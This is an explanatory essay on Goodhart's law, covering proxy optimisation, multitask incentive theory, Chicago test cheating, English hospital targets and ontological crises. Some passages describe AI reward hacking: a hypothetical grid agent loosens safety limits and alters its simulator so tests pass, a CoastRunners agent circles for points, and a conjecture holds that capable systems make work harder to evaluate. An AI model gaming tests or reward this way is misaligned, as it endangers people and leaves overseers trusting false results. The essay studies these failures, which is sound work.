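Armstrong thinks people worry about Goodhart's law partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns. They would not trade an ideal world for one with twice as much friendship and no fun. He also shows that the robot's choice depends on which compromises are available. A square worth 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand one has an expected value of about 0.60, so the robot prefers it to the left square. But if another square is worth 1.5 under the left-hand goal and −0.1 under the right-hand one, its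 expected value is about 0.70, and the robot would go there even though doing so makes things worse if the right-hand goal is correct.

The argument offers little reassurance about omitted features, because it assumes that the true goal is one of the robot's candidates and that its probability isn't too low merely because it is complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. The condition fails if the proxy leaves out something valuable and none of the other candidates includes it. In this argument, the robot also cannot learn more about its goal. Rohin Shah notes in a comment on Armstrong's post that if it could, settling on the most likely goal would almost always be worse.

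### How much a safe objective would need to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that fixing the proxy by writing a more complete objective would take an impractical amount of information if the AI agent is sufficiently capable. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produce them. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance, and the agent learns how its environment works and follows the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

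They define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a plan chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained control system would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises an objective chosen without that information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

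Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and count any expected true value below it as catastrophic. If the threshold is as high as the contemporary value, this definition is broad enough to include results only slightly worse than not using the AI at all.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to stay at or above the threshold:

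bits required ≥ D / p,

where p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence:

D = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)),

where T is the threshold and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the rewards behind it.

A simplified case shows why p matters so much. Suppose only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones when writing the objective. We can model this by sorting the outcomes at random into a thousand groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the proxy needs to put a good outcome at the top of nearly every group, so the designer must supply about D bits for each of the thousand groups.

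With T = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p and q are both one in a billion, it needs about 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. This much information would be easy to store but might be hard to obtain from people, because a choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit. The designer would need at least 4 million comparisons in the first case and 14 billion in the second.

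Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabyte estimate is for describing one outcome exactly. D depends only on the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, which is much smaller unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

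The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Learning that one outcome is good would then reveal nothing about any other, even an almost identical one. Human preferences are clearly not like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. The theorem further assumes that what the designer values is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

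A second theorem allows some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and that rewards for different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible if the groups are narrow. But a capable agent could probably reach a group as broad as "the power grid keeps running" in almost any environment. With p close to 1, the bound in the first case above would fall to about 4 bits. The argument's strength depends on whether people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad categories or a huge number of narrow ones.

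Marklund and colleagues illustrate catastrophe with a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a major blackout. A designer who noticed this could change the objective to forbid it, but it is difficult to list every such possibility in advance.

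### Why a less capable agent can be safer and still useful

An incompetent agent would be much less dangerous to the grid, because getting even one change to the software accepted takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than none, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent starts by choosing at random among the plans that look best without any information. It then shifts towards plans with a higher proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from its random choice. Some proxy and some amount of optimisation pressure will raise expected true value above the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The proof assumes that the sets of plans and outcomes are finite and that the initial plans have some chance of differing in true value.

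The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent random noise. Shrinking the fraction makes the proxy as uninformative as necessary. As pressure increases from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate equal to the fraction times the average variance in true reward among the initial plans. Suppose two plans look equally good, but one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the fraction is 0.1, the initial rate is 0.025, so a pressure of 0.1 raises the average to about 0.5025.

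Marklund and colleagues claim that the right constraint on capability "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be very small. It also doesn't specify how much pressure the designer should apply. Because the noise in the proof is independent of the true reward, the proxy there doesn't systematically neglect anything.

When a proxy omits features, even slight optimisation can do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that sufficiently small steps help if the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivity and values them correctly at the starting point, and if the optimiser sacrifices omitted features only to raise counted ones. On the route in the website example, this stops being true once revenue and engagement reach 5, so they suggest updating the proxy as conditions change.

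## When people change their behaviour because they are measured

Conditions can also change because people use the proxy. A publication count may track good research well until the department starts to act on the count. The head may then raise it without improving the research, or the staff may find ways to score well that the head did not intend. Both can happen even when the count has little random error.

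### Acting on a symptom

In the simplest kind of causal failure, someone changes a measure that depends on the outcome but does not affect it. For example, a thermometer shows whether a patient has a fever, but holding it in cold water does not cure the patient.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where someone intervenes partway along the causal chain from goal to proxy. Suppose good research brings invitations to write for journals, and the invitations lead to publications. If the head of department obtains invitations through personal contacts, publications rise but the research doesn't improve. In other cases, the goal and the proxy have a common cause. Extra funding might improve a department's research and increase its publications. But once every department has plenty of funding, differences in funding no longer explain why some publish more than others, so the number of publications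 is a weaker guide to whose research is better.

The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, concerns policies that people adapt to. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point that inflation exceeds expectations. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is one point lower in years with 4% inflation, so an economist who studies the records may recommend 4% as a permanent policy. The policy lowers unemployment only until people expect 4% inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment then returns to its old level, while inflation stays at 4%.

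Nobody in this example is trying to manipulate a statistic. The relationship in the records was real, but it depended on what people expected under the old policy. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists need to model how people make decisions.

### Gaming the measure

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that adversarial failures can occur even if nobody offers a reward for a high score. Suppose an employer hires the top scorers on a test, and a training company wants its favourite candidates to get the jobs. The company can coach them in whatever raises scores besides ability. The coaching helps them get hired only because the employer selects on the test. The top scorers then include many of the company's favourites, and a stricter threshold may favour them even more.

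If people are rewarded for their score, as in the story of the cobras, they have a direct reason to raise it. An employer who expects this still has to decide how strongly to tie rewards to the score.

### Why a fixed wage can be better than a bonus

Economists study this as a problem between a *principal*, whose interests are at stake, and an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf. In the older theory, the agent had one task, and the main argument against a large bonus was risk. Measured output depends partly on luck, so a bonus makes the agent's income uncertain, and the principal has to compensate the agent for the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found this theory hard to reconcile with the large number of people who receive a fixed wage. In their model, the agent has several tasks, some of which the principal cannot measure.

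For example, suppose a worker willingly gives 10 hours and splits them as asked. Output is the hours on task one multiplied by the hours on task two, so 5 hours on each yield 25. Working more than 10 hours is unpleasant, and a total of h hours causes discomfort equivalent to losing (h − 10)²/2 units of output. The employer can measure only task one and offers a bonus worth 2 units of output for each hour on it. The worker keeps adding hours until the discomfort of another would equal the bonus for it, which happens at 12. An hour on task two is just as tiring and earns nothing, so all 12 go to task one.

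| Pay | Hours on task one | Hours on task two | Output | Cost of extra hours | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Bonus of 2 on task one | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bonus of 2 on both tasks | 6 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 |

A smaller bonus on task one would not help. Even a bonus of 0.01 makes an hour on task one pay better than an hour on task two, so task two gets no time and output is zero. A penalty on task one would also lead to zero output, because the worker would then avoid that task. The employer therefore does best with no bonus on task one, even if task one is measured perfectly and the worker does not mind risk. The last row shows that bonuses would be useful if the employer could measure both tasks.

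This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition. It depends on three strong assumptions: the worker works some hours without a bonus, doesn't care how they are divided between tasks, and produces nothing of value without the unmeasured task. If output were the sum of the hours, a bonus of 1 on task one would raise output from 10 to 11 at a cost of only 0.5.

A more general formula covers cases between these extremes. When the principal can measure only the first of two tasks and the agent does some of both, the best bonus rate is

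α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks one and two. The C terms describe how the cost of extra effort on one task changes with effort on either task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on task two the agent gives up for each extra unit on task one. The top of the fraction is therefore the value of extra effort on task one minus the value of the effort it displaces. The bottom reduces the bonus if the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

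Suppose a teacher's pupils are tested on basic skills but not on reasoning, and each extra unit of effort the teacher puts into basic skills is worth 1 but displaces 0.4 units of effort on reasoning. If effort on reasoning is also worth 1 per unit and the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If effort on reasoning is worth 3 per unit, the same formula gives 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2, which is a penalty for higher scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a penalty won't work if the person being measured can lower the score without any effort, and the best bonus is then zero. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the displacement is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for basic skills alone.

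The theory also suggests alternatives to weaker incentives. A principal can give the measurable tasks to one worker, who can earn a bonus, and the unmeasurable ones to another, who earns a fixed wage. If one job has to combine both kinds of task, the principal can restrict other activities that compete for the worker's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits the theory. In a study of electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. These patterns have other possible explanations, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite the rarity of bonuses for finishing home renovations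 on time, but acknowledge that this could be because owners often change the design during the work, which would make a deadline meaningless.

### When the measure is right only on average

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), the economist George Baker showed that incentives can be weak even when the agent has a single task and doesn't mind risk. A measure's value as a basis for incentives depends on whether the effort that raises the measure also raises true value, which correlation between the measure and true value doesn't guarantee.

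Suppose a worker faces two equally common kinds of day and can tell them apart. An hour's effort always adds 1 to true value, but it adds 2 to the measure on "visible" days and nothing on "invisible" days. On average, the measure therefore rises by 1 per hour, matching true value. If the burden of e hours of effort on the worker is e²/2, the ideal is one hour every day, for an average net gain of 0.5.

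With a bonus of 1 per point, the worker puts in two hours on visible days and none on invisible ones. True value and cost both average 1, so there is no net gain. Halving the bonus leads to one hour on visible days and an average net gain of 0.25, the highest possible with this measure. In general, if an hour adds v to true value and p to the measure, the best bonus rate is the average of v × p divided by the average of p².

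Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can reproduce Baker's by treating effort in different situations as different tasks. A department's publication count may correlate well with the quality of its research because able researchers publish more and do better work. But if the extra papers written in response to a bonus are worthless, the correlation does not justify paying the bonus.

### Cheating in Chicago schools

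In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who raised their pupils' test scores by cheating, for example by altering answer sheets. They used pupils' answers to individual test questions in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a block of questions, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. In ordinary classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt used classrooms with unremarkable answers to estimate how many classrooms with the most suspicious answers should have had unusual scores by chance. The number above that estimate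 implied cheating in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cut-offs.

This is probably an underestimate, because the method caught the cheating less than 60% of the time in simulations where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class. It found no cheating in imaginary classes of randomly chosen pupils.

In spring 2002, the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that ruled out teachers cheating. The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score points. The citywide average gain on the ordinary test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

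| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random sample (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classrooms with both signs of cheating lost most of their excess gain, while those with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs. The method could therefore distinguish good teaching from cheating.

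Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it later stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes whose past results were one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Cheating in those classes would have brought little benefit, since few of their pupils or schools were at risk.

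None of this shows that the reforms did more harm than good. Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement, and they think proper test security would greatly reduce this form of cheating at fairly low cost. They are less optimistic about preventing every other way of gaming the system. Schools have, for example, suspended disruptive pupils during test periods and given pupils more calories on test days.

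### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000, the English government introduced limits on how long patients could wait for non-emergency hospital treatment. By March 2001, no patient was to wait more than 18 months, and the limit fell in stages to six months by December 2005. Hospitals' results were public, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had the same health policy as England until 1999 but did not adopt this regime.

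*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England and Scotland before and after the change. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict. Propper and colleagues found no reduction in emergency admissions or length of stay.

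Most of the 13-day difference came from longer waits in Scotland. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the estimates imply that the average Scottish wait rose by about 12 days while the English average fell by less than one day. The estimated benefit therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. This is plausible because Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar pattern to Scotland.

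Hospitals gamed the target to some extent by removing patients from the waiting list or suspending them from it, since time spent suspended did not count. Propper and colleagues saw no sign that this harmed patients, but their main measures of quality were death rates, which would not show whether someone spent longer in pain waiting for a new hip. Waits at the 10th and 25th percentiles also rose by about a day. *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* (Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso, 2015) found that some hospitals treated everyone faster, while others traded off patients with short waits against those with long waits.

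A separate target, in force since 2004, required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had no records of waiting times from before the target and no comparison country, so they used the large spike in visits that ended just before four hours. They estimated the smooth distribution of waits they would have expected without the target, then compared treatment and deaths around the spike with what they would expect from the mix of patients there.

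The four-hour NHS waiting time target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 21 minutes in the published version by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023). It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors ordered more tests and admitted patients who then received little further treatment, apparently to meet the target. This raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, their risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

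These estimates assume that how staff chose which patients to hurry through was unrelated to the patients' chances of survival. Gruber and colleagues tested this and found no difference in the characteristics they could observe, although staff may have known things that weren't in the records. They also checked whether the benefit came from shorter waits or extra admissions. The fall in deaths varied with the severity of patients' conditions, which affected how much time the target saved them. It did not vary with how crowded the wards were, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. Shorter waits are therefore the more likely explanation.

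The hospital targets probably worked better than a test score that teachers can alter, because waiting is bad in itself and can be dangerous, so many ways of reducing a patient's wait help the patient. Gaming and real improvement occurred together, so evidence of gaming alone does not show that a target has failed.

### The multitask model applied to AI

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. *Reward hacking* usually means getting a high reward or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Wang and Huang use the term more broadly, for any shift of effort towards the qualities the evaluation covers.

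They assume that an AI system has limited resources, that its work has several qualities, and that it responds to an evaluation covering only some of them. They also assume that it behaves as if it were maximising these qualities, weighted by a mixture of the evaluation's weights and its designers' true weights. If w is the true weight of a quality and r its weight in the evaluation, the system gives that quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. A higher λ gives the evaluation more influence on behaviour.

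They derive from this that the system puts too little effort into the qualities outside the evaluation, and that true value is lower than it could be. Suppose two qualities are equally important, and each yields the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one, at its true weight. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality, and true value is 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% there and the loss is 23%. Some loss is inevitable under these assumptions, but it can be small.

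Wang and Huang propose predicting these distortions before release by calculating λr/w + (1 − λ) for each covered quality and 1 − λ for the others. Developers can often calculate r from the reward model, but they would still have to find w, which is usually the hard part.

Wang and Huang also analyse AI agents that use tools. They assume that many pairs of tools interact and that each such pair adds at least one quality to check. If every pair interacts, four tools involve at least 10 qualities and 20 tools at least 210. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool would then cover at most 80% of the qualities for four tools and 19% for 20. They prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

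That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that lower coverage means more distortion, which their earlier result doesn't establish. In the same square-root example, with λ = 0.5 and these numbers of equally important qualities, the loss is 2.4% with four tools, 5.0% with 20 and only 0.9% with 200. An evaluation that covers almost nothing diverts little effort, so the system's remaining concern for its designers' goals guides nearly everything the system does. The fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model works for a similar reason. The loss could still grow if the few covered qualities carried very large rewards, or if λ rose with the number of tools.

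Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest testing whether giving the same model more tools makes its work worse in ways the evaluation doesn't cover. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system would start to produce work that is harder to evaluate, because this would earn more reward than improving the work.

### Whether the goal was ever unclear

Yohan John and co-authors argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that similar failures occur throughout biology and society. In their account of *proxy failure*, a regulator uses a proxy to pursue a goal, and agents whose success depends on the proxy come to score well on it without serving the goal. This can happen without any intent on the agents' part. For example, peahens that choose mates by their tails favour males with larger tails, whether or not those males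 are healthier. The title's dead rats refer to colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and people cut off the tails and let the rats live.

Some commentators on the paper object that many apparent cases of proxy failure are deliberate misunderstandings. A child who is told to put a tablet down may place it on a table and carry on watching. The child knew what the parent meant, and the parent had not replaced a complicated goal with a crude measure. The people of Hanoi could presumably also tell that the authorities wanted fewer rats. The commentators think John and co-authors' account should be extended to such cases rather than rejected. Adding conditions to a request may only create more loopholes for somebody determined to misunderstand it. An appeal to shared understanding might work on a person, though not on a machine that only maximises a formula. The Chicago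 teachers who altered answer sheets must also have known that the scores were supposed to show what pupils had learned, so a more complete test would probably not have stopped them.

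## When outcomes can no longer be judged

A supervised retest exposed the cheating in Chicago by showing what the pupils had learned, and records of deaths helped to show whether a hospital target was working. Sometimes no such check is possible, because the people with a stake in an outcome cannot tell whether it is good even when they can see all of it.

### The Goodhart boundary and crash space

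In a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022), an essay about bargaining theory, Nesov discusses how far a conflict can escalate when bargaining fails. He places the Goodhart boundary "where agents lose ability to assess value of outcomes". He doesn't define it formally, but his wording makes it relative to an agent, so the same outcome can be beyond a child's boundary and well within a doctor's.

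The Goodhart boundary, past which people can't recognise their mistake even in hindsight, is different from the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper about AI training, argues that nobody can locate this second point, the "Goodhart breakpoint", in advance. People who pass the breakpoint can still discover their mistake afterwards.

Nesov calls the region beyond the boundary *crash space*, a term he takes from the novelist R. Scott Bakker. Bakker starts from the fact that people predict and judge one another without knowing how brains work, by relying on simple cues. These cues are useful only while they stay linked to what they used to indicate. If people or their surroundings change enough, the cues still seem to apply but no longer work.

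In Bakker's short story "Crash Space", people can switch their own emotions on and off. Guilt normally restrains people partly because they can't decide to stop feeling it. Someone who can might turn down her guilt and her concern for tomorrow for one reckless evening. She then has less motive to turn them back up, so she may turn them down further. People already do this a little, for example when they suppress the urge to leave the dentist's chair, but an ordinary brain limits how far they can go.

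### Uncertainty, error and standards that give no answer

An agent who says "I can't judge this" may be in one of three different conditions. In the mildest, the agent is uncertain but can still form an expectation. Suppose Garry Kasparov gives a beginner a plan for a game of chess. The beginner can't tell whether the plan is good, but knows what winning is. If people who follow Kasparov's plans win nine games in ten, the beginner can expect 0.9 wins, and will find out the result when the game ends. The outcome is within the beginner's Goodhart boundary, even though the beginner can't understand the plan.

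In other cases, checking is possible but expensive. Catalini (2026) argues that as AI makes measurable work cheap, profits will move to whatever remains scarce, including reliable verification and the ability to insure outcomes. This argument still assumes there is something to verify, because an insurer can't cover a loss unless both sides can agree on what would count as one.

In the second condition, the agent judges confidently and wrongly. For example, the woman who turned off her guilt might lose her savings and most of her friends in a year, and still sincerely say the year went well. A year earlier, she would have been appalled. The case is difficult because she judges as easily as ever, so nothing prompts her to doubt her answer. A friend who still has ordinary emotions could see the problem.

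Optimisation can produce the same kind of error without changing the evaluator. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could trust human judgement of proposals heavily optimised to look good to humans. They infer that the problem would remain even if an AI system's judgements about value matched a human's perfectly.

In the third condition, the agent's standards do not determine an answer. If beings could each divide into a million people the day before an election and merge again the day after, the principle "one person, one vote" would leave open whether each being should get one vote or a million. Knowing more about how the beings divide would not settle this, and nobody has made a mistake that a friend could point out. The principle depends on voters staying separate, as every voter so far has.

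One sign that a person can no longer judge outcomes is that their answer depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read the arguments. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of trying to help a toddler achieve her goals. The helper may find that they can make her seem to want almost anything by changing how they set up the questions.

Nesov's phrase clearly covers cases that a standard doesn't settle. It probably also covers confident error, since someone who always answers "yes" isn't assessing anything, but it doesn't cover ordinary uncertainty. More information helps with uncertainty, and an outside check helps with error. When a standard doesn't settle a case, people have to decide how to extend it.

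### Why a valuation has a limited domain

People learn what to value, and which signs of value to trust, from a limited range of cases. In extremal failure, optimisation goes outside that range, and what they learned no longer holds. This can happen because they learned too simple a rule. Suppose that x units of sugar a day benefit a person's health by 10x − x². For somebody who has never had more than two units a day, the rule "each unit is worth 8" is almost right. It gives the correct benefit of 16 for two units, and 8 instead of 9 for one. But at 10 units it gives 80 when the true benefit is zero, and at 12 it gives 96 when the true figure is −24.

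Alternatively, the rule may be accurate for the cases people learned it from, but the extreme cases may have a different cause. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. His height was caused by a pituitary disorder, so measuring more people of ordinary height would not have helped anyone predict how well he could play.

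A limit on what is possible can have a similar effect. Suppose that the proxy score U and true value V are both normal with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, except that no option has U² + V² greater than 25. An option with a score of 2 has an expected true value of about 1.8. Average true value rises to a peak of about 3 at a score of around 3.6, then falls to zero at the highest possible score, 5. Fewer than one option in 10,000 scores above 3.6, so somebody who looked through a few hundred would probably see nothing wrong with the proxy.

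Demski and Garrabrant find extremal failure especially worrying because weak optimisation may show little or no sign of the problem before stronger optimisation reaches very different conditions. An evaluator's judgement can fail in the same way. A referee who learned to recognise good work by reading ordinary papers may be unable to reliably judge a paper unlike any of them.

A valuation with a limited domain is safe to optimise if nothing outside that domain can happen. For example, an AI system that learns to maximise its score in the Atari game Breakout becomes good at the game. The score is an imperfect proxy because bricks farther back earn more points, so the system will tend to aim for those first even if a human player would rather finish the round quickly. But the system can only move a paddle, and no sequence of moves that earns a high score is terrible play.

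Keeping the environment small isn't always enough. OpenAI trained a system to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in a circle, collecting the same three power-ups. The boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race. Anyone watching could see that the system had failed, so the failure was well within their Goodhart boundary.

### When the concepts in a goal stop applying

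Sometimes an agent's new understanding of the world doesn't include the things it valued. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states or objects in its model of the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer specifies which states are better.

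De Blanc proposes translating the new states into old ones. A function φ gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old state, and U gives the utility of each old state. The agent can then value the new state at the average of U, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a function that translates old states into new ones. A search adjusts both functions until the old and new models reproduce each other's predictions about the results of actions and the agent's observations as closely as possible. KL divergence measures the mismatch.

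He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, the new right end corresponded almost exactly to the old one, so it received a utility of 1 and every other square received 0, as most people would expect.

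The result is less clear if the goal is instead to stand on the second square from the left. In de Blanc's solution, the new middle square corresponds to each of the old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The second square would therefore get a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, but nothing in the original goal implies that the middle square is half as good.

De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. An agent could also avoid the problem by stating all its beliefs and goals in one fixed set of concepts. Its utility function would continue to apply, but it would have to describe whatever it discovers in the old terms or become increasingly confused.

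People rarely have this trouble with physics. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people value things that appear in high-level descriptions of the world, such as tables and chairs, so their values can survive even radical changes in ideas about what those things are made of. Somebody who wants a warm room still wants one after learning quantum mechanics. They leave open what happens if the high-level description changes. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of believers who lose their faith in God. They may find that goals based on that faith no longer make sense, and have to rebuild their preferences around a new view of life. The beings that divide before an election pose a similar problem, because they don't fit the usual concept of a person.

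### An outcome can be impossible to judge and still be good

Nesov says that ending up in crash space isn't the worst possible outcome and "could even have high utility". He calls the two kinds of badness "orthogonal", meaning that an outcome can be good or bad whether or not we can assess it.

| | The person affected can judge it | The person affected cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A department's research improves, and its members can tell from reading it | A toddler has an operation that saves her hearing |
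| Bad | A department publishes five versions of one paper, and its members can tell from reading them | A toddler has an operation that she did not need |

The two operations are a fair test of Nesov's claim because they may seem exactly the same to the toddler. Both are frightening and painful, and she can't assess either, but one is good for her and the other is bad.

It helps, though, that a doctor can tell the operations apart and that the toddler may be able to when she is older. Nesov's own examples have no outsider like the doctor. In both, an AI system ignores all of humanity's *boundaries*, Critch's term for the separations that protect a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, fences and national borders. The result is worthless in one example and the best possible outcome for humanity in the other.

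The second example only makes sense if the outcome has a true value that nobody affected can currently recognise. That is easy to accept if people are mistaken or uninformed, but harder if their standards don't settle whether the outcome is good. The outcome could be called good if people would approve of it after learning more and thinking for long enough, but they might reach different conclusions depending on how they went about it. There would then be no fact about whether the outcome was good, and it would not fit into either row of the table. Nesov's claim therefore holds for ignorance and error, but where people's standards don't settle the question, it depends on a further assumption about what reflection would reveal.

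Independence in this sense also allows bad outcomes to be more likely than good ones. Nesov thinks the worthless result is likely if AI isn't aligned with human values, and the excellent one is almost certainly impossible in practice. This is reasonable, because a system that pursues something other than true value would need extraordinary luck to produce the best outcome.

Losing the ability to judge outcomes also does harm of its own. Suppose the present situation is worth 10, and a change has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 and a 95% chance of producing something worth nothing. If people can judge the result and undo the change without loss, they should try it, because its expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. If they can't judge the result, they won't know whether to undo the change. Keeping it regardless has an expected value of only 5, so they would do better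 not to try it. The ability to judge is therefore worth 4.5 here, even though it doesn't affect the possible results.

### When the measure becomes the standard

An agent can lose the ability to criticise a proxy even in familiar situations. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two people on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the daily target on their step counters. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

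*Value capture*, as Nguyen defines it, has three parts:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
- Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
- They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

A person can use a proxy without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a number of steps each day, then ask after a few months whether her body feels any better. If it doesn't, she can choose another target, because she still judges the step count by her idea of health. After value capture, she would judge the experiment by the number of steps, so it would always seem to have worked.

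This can happen even if she describes her values as she did before. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge a paper's success by its citations. If he then writes more papers like the most cited ones, he is using citations to guide his work, although he would deny that they are his goal. A forum post about Nguyen's paper, also called *Value capture*, notes that many ordinary cases of Goodhart's law involve optimising a proxy without this change in values.

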